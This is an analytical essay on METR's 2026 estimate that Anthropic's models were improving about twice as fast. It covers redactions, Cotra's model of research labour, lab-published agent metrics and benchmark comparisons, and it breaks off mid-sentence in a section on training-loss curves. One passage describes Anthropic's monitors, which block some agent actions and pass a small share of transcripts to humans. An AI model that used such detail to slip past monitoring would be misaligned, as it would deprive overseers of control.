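METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and went through internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's list of this material, which Mowshowitz quotes, also includes measurements from pretraining and RL, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. METR called this access unprecedented.

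METR never used the unreleased models. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither requested nor received permission to use them. It worked from records and interviews instead, so it depended on scores that Anthropic supplied. Anthropic gave METR more than METR had expected, but could refuse individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

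METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided its models for free, and METR used them mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR had the right to tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

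### How much faster the models were improving

Most of the team concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double their old rate, meaning the average between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or three times the old rate.

Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade, so the finding is mostly about test scores. METR said it was uncertain how far the gains carried over to broader abilities in the real world. AP (2026) summarised the finding without that qualification, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

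The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the possible error in each model's score. It doesn't account for uncertainty about which models to include or how the index turns test results into capability. When METR tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

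This assumption matters most near the top of a test. On the S-shaped curve the ECI uses, going from 90% to 95% takes 3.7 times as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 55%. If the tasks were spread evenly from easy to hard, both steps would take the same gain. Newer models score closer to the top, so their progress looks faster on the S-shaped curve than it would with an even spread. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, which makes the choice of curve matter more each year.

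METR's estimate also depends heavily on the choice of models, and it fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR offered two possible explanations. One is that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would mean Anthropic's acceleration was smaller than it looks. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make its own record the better guide to its progress.

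By a rough calculation, a lab that had fallen moderately behind could produce this gap by catching up, without the whole field moving twice as fast. Suppose the best Anthropic model and the best model overall both used to gain 14 points a year. At 1.9 times that pace, Anthropic would gain 26.6 points in a year, and at 1.4 times, the overall record would gain 19.6. Both could be true if Anthropic had started the year seven points behind the leader, which is half a year of progress at the old pace, and finished level.

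### Why internal models changed the picture

The public models also fit a simpler explanation: Mythos Preview was a one-time jump, and the pace of progress never changed. An invented example shows why it took later models to rule this out. Suppose again that the old trend was 14 points a year. In one case, progress has run at 1.9 times that pace since October 2025. In the other, the pace stayed the same, but one model in April 2026 brought a permanent gain of six points, about the size of Mythos Preview's lead. The table shows how far above the old trend the best model would be in each case.

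| Date | Faster pace since October 2025 | Single jump in April 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 6.3 points | 6 points | 0.3 points |
| June 2026 | 8.4 points | 6 points | 2.4 points |
| October 2026 | 12.6 points | 6 points | 6.6 points |

In April nobody could have told the two apart, and in June the difference would still have been about as large as the error in a single score. By October it would have been easy to see, but only for someone with access to October's models. The public waited 15 weeks for a model of Mythos Preview's class. With the same delay, outsiders in October would have had the models that Anthropic's staff had in June.

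The published estimates of the speed-up rose, as one would expect if the faster pace was real. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for a Haiku model, one of the company's small models, gave about 1.7, and adding more internal models raised this to about 1.9. Brinsa also reports that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

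METR's assessment plots each model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, so a model that never went on sale can appear on the same timeline as those that did. Mixing internal dates with release dates would distort the trend. If the older models were plotted by release date and the newest by an internal date two months earlier, a year of progress would seem to have taken ten months, and the pace would look 20% too fast.

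An internal model does not necessarily steepen the trend. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described two unreleased models, and the better one, "Model 2", was only 1.5 AECI points ahead of Mythos 5. Mowshowitz estimated in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this lead amounts to about a month of progress. But Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic had not given the model many general skills because it was for internal use only. If so, the AECI may understate how useful such a model is to the lab.

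### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Taken literally, the figure means Anthropic without AI's help would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate instead of 2 times.

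Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much was due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both could have been right about their own part of the company.

AI was still mostly helping people do research. METR reported that it could not yet make highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

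The acceleration could also be partly due to a low baseline. Anthropic's models improved relatively slowly for a while before late 2025, so a return to their normal rate would look like a speed-up. If that normal rate was 15% higher than the average METR used, for example, the acceleration factor would fall from 1.9 to about 1.65.

### The redactions

METR listed the subjects on which it had seen evidence that it could not describe. They included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better the training methods had become), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

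Anthropic's reason for not making the information public was that competitors could use it. METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy as responsible scaling officer, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. According to Brinsa, McCandlish accepted that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but said that rivals could use such commercially sensitive details to speed up their own research.

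That reason is plausible, because a figure showing which training method had brought the largest gains would be valuable to a competitor. But the redactions also prevent anyone from testing the company's account of itself, and readers can't tell which of the removed figures a rival could have used. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none, and he wants Congress to see the full version.

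Despite the redactions, readers can see from the AECI that scores rose faster, and by roughly how much. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is not much narrower than the 1.1 to 2.9 that the AECI gave under different assumptions, so METR does not seem to have estimated the pace very precisely even with the hidden evidence. The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration depends much more on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

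There is some reason to trust METR on this because, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. But a single company gave METR access, supplied the data and chose what to withhold, and even people who had read everything disagreed about what it meant.

### What Anthropic had told the public

In February, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that there was very little chance of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR published a review that agreed with this conclusion but not with Anthropic's argument for it.

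Part of that case was a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. When Anthropic summarised the results, it counted a missing response as a negative one. METR also objected that AI could add to the danger by substantially accelerating research before it fully automated it.

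METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Readers of the February report could not have fully repeated METR's assessment. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on unpublished material, including internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

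The next risk report, published in August, described the situation as of July 15. According to the public version, AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which Brinsa describes as less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

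METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures for one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was accurate about the central estimate. But a reader who saw only that sentence could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have known that Anthropic considered a figure above two plausible. The public learned of the 1.97 figure on November 5, 16 weeks after the date it described.

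The factor of two mattered because Anthropic had tied a safety threshold to it. METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold in the July version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's set of safety commitments. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly the automation of research rather than more computing power or other inputs.

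In the first week of November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded on November 6 that the company appeared to have crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

METR's finding alone does not settle whether Cotra was right. The policy compares progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate, whereas METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had progressed unusually slowly for part of that time, a doubling by METR's measure would fall short of one under the policy. But the policy also counts an expected doubling, so Anthropic could meet the threshold before measuring one. Either way, investors read in November that the company might be about to meet the threshold. In its public risk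 report three months earlier, Anthropic had said it was some distance from the threshold, but not how far.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

According to Cotra, when a lab's models improve twice as fast, its researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two, because they control only some of the inputs to progress and the others limit the overall gain. She works backwards from the doubling in three steps.

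She begins by splitting progress into two parts. A lab can train a model with more computing power, or it can find better training methods that get more out of the same computing power. The effects multiply, so their growth rates add:

$$g_{\text{total}} = g_{\text{methods}} + g_{\text{compute}}$$

METR found that growth in training compute had not sped up. Better methods must then have supplied all of the extra progress. If methods used to account for a share $s$ of progress, doubling the total requires them to improve faster by a factor of

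$$r = 1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

If methods and computing power contributed equally in the past, $s$ is one half and $r$ is 3. If methods contributed two-thirds, $r$ is 2.5. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

The next step is about how researchers find better methods. They need ideas and labour, but also computing power to run experiments. Cotra combines the two in a Cobb-Douglas function, a formula economists use for production from several inputs that can partly replace each other. With equal weights it is

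$$r = L^{1/2}\,K^{1/2}$$

where $L$ is the gain in research labour and $K$ the gain in computing power for experiments, both relative to their old trends. If $K$ has not changed, it equals 1, and $L = r^2$. Methods that improve two to three times as fast then require a gain in labour of four to nine times.

Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. A lab that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster, so it needs a steadily growing gain from AI to keep up the new pace. She thinks the gain might have to be about tenfold after several months, though she calls the figure very uncertain. If $r$ is 2.5, the formula gives 6.25, and the required gain rises to ten if each discovery takes only about 26% more combined research effort than it would have on the old path.

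A tenfold gain is more than the gain from giving each researcher nine colleagues, since ten people working together rarely get ten times as much done. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside, so they think, read and type ten times as fast, but their experiments still run at the ordinary speed. She doubts Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring more people, however many it hired.

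The squaring in the second step makes the result very sensitive to its assumptions. The next table starts from a case in which overall progress doubles, AI causes all of the speed-up, methods previously accounted for half of progress, and labour and experiments have equal weight. Each later row changes one assumption. No row includes the allowance for harder ideas.

| Assumption changed | Speed-up in finding methods | Gain in labour |
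|---|---|---|
| None | 3 times | 9 times |
| Methods used to bring two-thirds of progress | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| AI caused 80% of the speed-up | 2.1 times (AI's part) | 4.6 times |
| Computing power for experiments also doubled relative to its trend | 3 times | 4.5 times |
| Labour has a weight of 70% | 3 times | 4.8 times |
| Labour has a weight of 30% | 3 times | 39 times |
| Overall progress is 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
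| Overall progress is 3 times as fast | 5 times | 25 times |

The weight given to labour affects the result most. Nobody outside Anthropic can see how much its research depends on experiments, and the company redacted METR's account of the bottlenecks. The size of the acceleration matters next most, and METR would not be surprised by a gain anywhere from less than threefold to 25-fold. Using METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the speed-up roughly halves the starting figure.

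Cotra found support in self-reports from Anthropic's staff. In October, staff answered informal Slack polls by clicking on an emoji, and their average answer was that Anthropic's best internal model sped up their own work about 12-fold. According to Brinsa, METR considered this very loose evidence. An emoji poll is weaker evidence than Anthropic's more formal survey, which METR had criticised in May.

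Reasonable assumptions give anything from about three to 39, so the closeness of 12 and ten means less than it seems to. The same formula also works in reverse. With the table's starting assumptions, a 12-fold gain would speed up the search for methods by $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5 times, and overall progress by 2.2 times. If staff had overestimated their gain threefold and the true gain was fourfold, overall progress would still be 1.5 times as fast. The poll is therefore consistent with METR's finding, but it would also have been consistent with a considerably smaller one.

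Staff may also have estimated something other than Cotra's $L$, which measures all of a researcher's useful work, including deciding what to try. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run, or may use the time saved on experiments that are less likely to work.

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the doubling counts against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, that extra research labour hardly helps unless computing power also grows faster. He argues that it does not count against a more moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that computing power eventually caps the speed-up at several times today's pace.

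Cotra's formula has no such cap, because enough labour can always make up for a lack of experiments. A related formula shows how much this could matter:

$$r = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{-1/2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{-2}$$

Under this formula, no amount of labour can speed up the search for methods more than fourfold. A threefold speed-up would take 42 times as much labour, compared with nine times under Cotra's formula. The gap is much smaller for a twofold speed-up, which would take about six times as much labour under this formula and four times under Cotra's. A moderate acceleration is therefore poor evidence about which formula is right, even though they differ greatly on how much further AI could speed up research.

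Davidson also suspects that part of the recent progress came from improvements being easier to find than before. If so, a smaller gain in labour would be enough to explain what METR measured. Cotra's third step instead assumes that faster progress has already made further improvements harder to find. Both could be true if improvements were easy to find in late 2025 and have been harder to find since.

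Thomas Kwa, another METR employee, tried to use the amount of code Anthropic's staff produced to infer the gain. If other work used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing could replace it, code output could never more than double, however fast AI wrote the code. A larger rise would therefore suggest that researchers can replace some of their other work with code, for instance by trying several ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to try. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. In one reader's experience, AI let people test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

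## What labs published about AI's work in their own research

METR had to leave most of its best evidence about Anthropic out of its public report, but by then the labs had begun to publish their own figures on how much research their AI agents were doing. OpenAI released figures on September 6 and November 18, 2026, Anthropic in September, and Google in October.

### How long OpenAI's agents run

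OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. OpenAI announced in the same post that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

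The figure measures only how long agents run. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday and explains that it includes subagents, which an agent launches to do parts of a job. Ten agents that each spend two and a half hours failing at a problem add as much to the total as ten that solve it in the same time. Tunguz compares the ratio to paying for a second and third shift, which is not the same as tripling productivity.

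By October, agents were running for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That was an elevenfold increase, which puts the starting point at about half a workday. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use at \$2,400 a day at list prices, up from a little over \$600 in mid-August. In its September post, OpenAI used "researcher" for anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

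Researchers were also writing code faster and running more experiments. In August the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown a lot, so staff might have run more experiments even without agents. The company's November post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), lists three outputs: lines of code changed, experiments, and OpenAI's own version of the ECI, the only one that measures what the resulting models can do.

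OpenAI also sorted the agents' work into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Between January and August, use grew in every phase, notably in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the text the agents produced. This is partly because the method measures the amount of text, and a good decision about what to try next can take one sentence, while the code to try it takes thousands of lines.

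Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken on those questions. Agents were probably solving these problems instead. This is some of the more convincing evidence of AI's work in research, because people wouldn't stop asking for help just to improve a statistic.

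In interviews for the November post, OpenAI's staff still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, the next model in the series to be released publicly.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If output is proportional to headcount, that answer implies that the agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times (1/0.6) as productive. That is far below the 12-fold gain in Anthropic's emoji poll, though the questions were different and both answers are guesses.

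### Success on delegated tasks

Running time becomes more informative when combined with how often agents finish what researchers ask them to do. OpenAI estimated how often they did so without human intervention:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

For the September post, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents had succeeded, and sorted tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. In the last six months of that data, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so researchers deserve part of the credit for many of those successes.

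Judging success is hard even for experts. On October 6 OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions of the proofs. The next day it revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. A grader checking the withdrawn manuscripts on the day of release might well have passed them.

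The main weakness of the success rates is that they shift when researchers change what they delegate. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for running and serving models. If monitoring made up 10% of a workload and serving code the rest, the average success rate would be 30%. If monitoring grew to 40%, the average would rise to 47% without the agents improving at either task.

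Changes in which tasks researchers delegate can also hide progress. If half of the tasks are easy, and agents complete 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, their average success rate is 50%. Suppose better agents complete 95% of the easy tasks and 45% of the hard ones, but researchers respond by giving them mostly hard tasks, so that only a tenth are easy. The average is still 50%, and anyone who saw only that number would think the agents had plateaued in real work.

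OpenAI said in September that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Splitting tasks by length corrects for some of this shift, but two three-hour tasks can still be very different. The increase from 23% to 46% is good evidence that agents became more useful to OpenAI's researchers, but weaker evidence of how much better the agents became.

### Anthropic's measures and Google's findings

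Anthropic avoided the delegation problem by starting from all its model-development work, including work that staff did not hand to an agent. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories within a larger hierarchy. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude evaluator then rated each kind of task on Epoch AI's scale, from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5).

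At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of the measured work in this way in August, up from less than 1% in February. These shares weight tasks by the human time they take. None of the work was fully autonomous, but AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of it.

The growth in the 26% figure is hard to interpret because the scale has discrete levels. A task counts as AI-led once AI does most of the work, so a small increase in AI's share could move a task from collaboration to AI leadership while changing little for the person supervising it. Because so much work is already at the collaborative level, a modest improvement could reclassify many tasks at once. The index also depends on Claude's ratings of its own contribution.

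Anthropic's second measure covers the oversight of agents. A monitoring system checks each action before an agent takes it and can block or change it. In August the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions and found that the system had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. Another system reviews completed work. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further checks, and about 50 of the highest-priority ones go to a person. These figures show how much the agents do and how little of it people read, but they don't directly measure the quality of the research.

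The third measure is how Anthropic split its computing power between AI development and safety research, which it calculated from usage between July 13 and July 20. The company warned that the split does not show how much effort goes into safety, because safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model. One week could also be unrepresentative, since a single large training run can dominate a week's usage. Anthropic said it wanted outside evaluators to monitor such measures in future, and that it would expect the numbers to shift if labs coordinated to slow down.

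Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. This does not contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic. The companies may have been at different stages, and agents can take over a lot of coding without much reducing the total time it takes to get from an idea to a better model.

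### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam argues that the new data show AI is far less capable in real work than benchmark trends imply. He used figures from OpenAI's November post and the Gemini 4 Argon model card to estimate the length of tasks that agents inside each company could complete 80% of the time. He then converted the ECI scores of matching models into METR time horizons. These benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as the internal estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google.

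Other comparisons gave larger gaps. The figure from the original AI 2027 scenario, an influential forecast of very rapid progress, was 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. For the best models available on September 1, Naam's conversion gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

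Twelve minutes may seem impossible to square with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. The explanation is that OpenAI's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so it also rises slowly as they get shorter. METR's logistic curve can give a rough check. Placing the two October rates at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a scale of doublings, gives

$$\beta = \ln\frac{0.46}{0.54} - \ln\frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx 0.46$$

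and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The 80% horizon is shorter by $1.39/\beta$, or three doublings, which makes it about 16 minutes. That is close to Naam's estimate, although it stretches the curve well below the tasks used to fit it.

The March rates give a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. In seven months, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Naam also says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The rough calculation is consistent with his claim at 80% success, but at 50% it gives a pace much closer to METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

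Naam also answered three objections, one of which is that the ECI is the wrong measure. Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier has risen in a straight line. It becomes an exponential curve only when converted to hours. If the conversion is too steep, the predicted horizon will exceed the real one by more each month. But METR's direct measurements also show a large gap. METR estimated an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Mythos Preview, about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, and by October that model was half a year old.

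Some of the remaining gap comes from how people measure task length and completion. METR's human times are for someone new to a project, whereas an estimate for a lab's own researcher may assume they already know the code, so the same job could count as four hours in one dataset and two in the other. OpenAI's researchers can also interrupt an agent that would eventually have succeeded, which nobody does in a benchmark. These differences make agents look worse for reasons unrelated to their ability. Naam can fairly reply that interruptions, unclear instructions and unfamiliar systems are part of the work agents are supposed to do.

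Another objection is that Anthropic may be ahead, since Naam had no comparable data from that company. A lead at Anthropic could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best models from any lab, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's results with benchmark estimates for matching models. The larger ratios are about four times the smaller ones, so differences between the models can account for at most a factor of about four.

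Anthropic's agents may still do better in real work than OpenAI's, but outsiders cannot check. Naam thinks it is irresponsible for Anthropic to say it is close to its threshold for dramatic acceleration without publishing data as detailed as OpenAI's. Outsiders could at least make the same comparison for all three companies if they had success rates for tasks of known length.

The last objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to make a training method work when no version of it would, or to find a fault in data that has none. Benchmark designers try to exclude such tasks. If 15% or 30% of the tasks OpenAI's researchers delegated were impossible, agents were more reliable on the rest than the raw rates suggest. The next table repeats the rough calculation for the possible tasks, assuming the impossible share was the same in both months and at every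 task length.

| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 15% | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 7 months |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 78 minutes | 4 months |

If 15% of the tasks were impossible, Naam's ratio of 33 would fall to about 16. If 30% were impossible, it would fall to about seven, which is still a substantial gap between benchmarks and work. Impossible tasks have a bigger effect on the measured pace of progress, because they always fail and so hide much of the improvement in the others. With 30% impossible, the 80% horizon would have been doubling almost as fast as METR's.

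Naam is therefore probably right that agents are several times less reliable in the labs' own work than people would expect from benchmark results. His claim that they are improving much more slowly depends heavily on what share of the tasks are impossible. A lab could estimate that share by asking researchers to attempt a random sample of the tasks that agents failed.

### What an eightfold rise in code implies

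Counts of the work that people and agents produce don't show how much of it adds to research progress. Anthropic reported in June that its contributors had merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the extra code made human review the bottleneck. Anthropic called this an example of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process can never save more than the time that part took. By that law, if Claude had done its 26% of the research work instantly and helped with nothing else, the same staff would have done only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work.

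Kwa used this eightfold rise to estimate the gain in a researcher's total output, assuming that AI had sped up only coding, which used to take half of the working time. If code and other work combine in the same way as labour and experiments do in Cotra's formula, total output rises by

$$8^{1/2} \approx 2.8 \text{ times}$$

Kwa then varied how easily extra code can replace other work, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. The rows below use his model and assume that researchers divide their time as productively as possible.

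| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code is a poor substitute) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 (Cotra's formula) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 (code is a good substitute) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The gain hardly changes because two effects almost cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time to that other work, so coding must have sped up enormously to produce eight times as much code, but most of the extra code is worth little. If code is a good substitute, a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same increase, and the extra code is worth more.

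The result changes much more if a line of code is worth less than it used to be. In an early METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing the eightfold rise in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise in useful code and a 2.1-fold gain in output. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, suggested that useful code might have risen only about 2.5-fold, because some of the new code is both wordy and barely useful. The gain would then be 1.6-fold. Kwa's own central estimate was about 2.5.

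Computing power also limits overall progress, so Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb estimates the overall speedup by raising the gain in labour to the power of 0.55. Under this rule, labour gains of 2.8, 2.1 and 1.6 times speed up overall progress by 1.8, 1.5 and 1.3 times. The same eightfold count could therefore mean that the pace of progress had almost doubled or that it had risen by about a third. This also explains how Kwa could estimate that AI had more than doubled researchers' output in the same year that Anthropic called AI's effect on its overall pace "well short of" a doubling.

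### Which plateaus would show up

The labs' data are best suited to detecting a plateau in real work. If agents' success rate on tasks of the same type and length stopped rising from one model generation to the next, agents would have stopped getting better at the research people give them. A lab would need to save a sample of old tasks and run each new model on all of them to rule out the possibility that people had started delegating different tasks. It would also need to know how many of the tasks were impossible, because a success rate that levels off at 70% may only mean that agents are completing every task that anyone could.

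The share of work that AI leads could also level off, but for reasons that have little to do with ability. Managers might require a person to approve certain decisions even when an agent could make them. And if the share approached 100%, it would have to stop rising, as scores on a saturated benchmark do.

None of these measures would show a plateau in pretraining loss or in how released products feel. Agent hours, code and experiments cannot show one in test scores either, and all three could keep rising while model progress slowed. If a lab ran ten times as many experiments but each was a tenth as likely to find an improvement, it would make discoveries at the same rate as before. Researchers might even run more agents because progress had become harder.

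A drop in work on one model can also make a lab's research seem to have slowed more than it has. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, in the RL work OpenAI analysed, the number of graphics processors (GPUs) allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs and that the total fell by only about 2%.

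Public records of discoveries provide a check that does not rely on the labs' own counts. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collected the history of improvements on seven optimisation problems, including training a small language model quickly, playing chess and compressing text. Language models had contributed to the records on two of them. None showed a clear acceleration comparable to those METR saw in mathematics and in finding software vulnerabilities. In a July discussion of how to measure AI's effect on research, METR (2026) had already warned that contributions to such problems are hard to compare with human effort, and that people mostly report the successes. So in the summer when OpenAI's agents began working more hours than its staff, public algorithms were improving at about their usual pace. The labs' own algorithms may have been improving faster,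 but the labs keep most of them secret.

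## The training-loss curves released in November and December 2026

Improvements in a lab's private training methods often appear first in the pretraining loss. OpenAI released figures for 13 models in November 2026, and Anthropic responded with its own curve on December 4. Both curves have flat stretches, but neither was flattening at its latest point.

### Scaling laws and why labs guarded the loss

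Loss is unusually good evidence because labs can forecast it. In the formula from the first section, subtracting the floor $E$ and taking logarithms gives a straight line:

$$\log(L - E) = \log A - \alpha \log C$$

A lab can train several small models, fit a line to their results and extend it to predict the result of a much larger run. Suppose three small runs, each with ten times the computing power of the one before, have removable losses of 0.500, 0.446 and 0.397. The line predicts 0.354 for a run ten times larger again. If that run reaches only 0.380, the loss has still fallen, so anyone without the line would see progress. The training team would see that ten times the computing power had reduced the loss only as much as 2.4 times should have.

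No test score or product gives such a clear check. Researchers have traditionally considered forecasts of test scores from the size of a training run unreliable. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple power law fits accuracy on several popular tests, as long as the ratio of training data to model size stays fixed. But outsiders can't use it without knowing the size of the run.

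Competitors can learn from the loss too, because it reflects the combined quality of a lab's data, model design and training methods. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that publishing the figures "took some consideration" for this reason. He decided that the need for shared safety measures across the industry mattered more than what competitors might learn.

### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI reports the logarithm of a quantity called perplexity, which is the same thing as the loss, as Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, explains. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next, then over $N$ tokens

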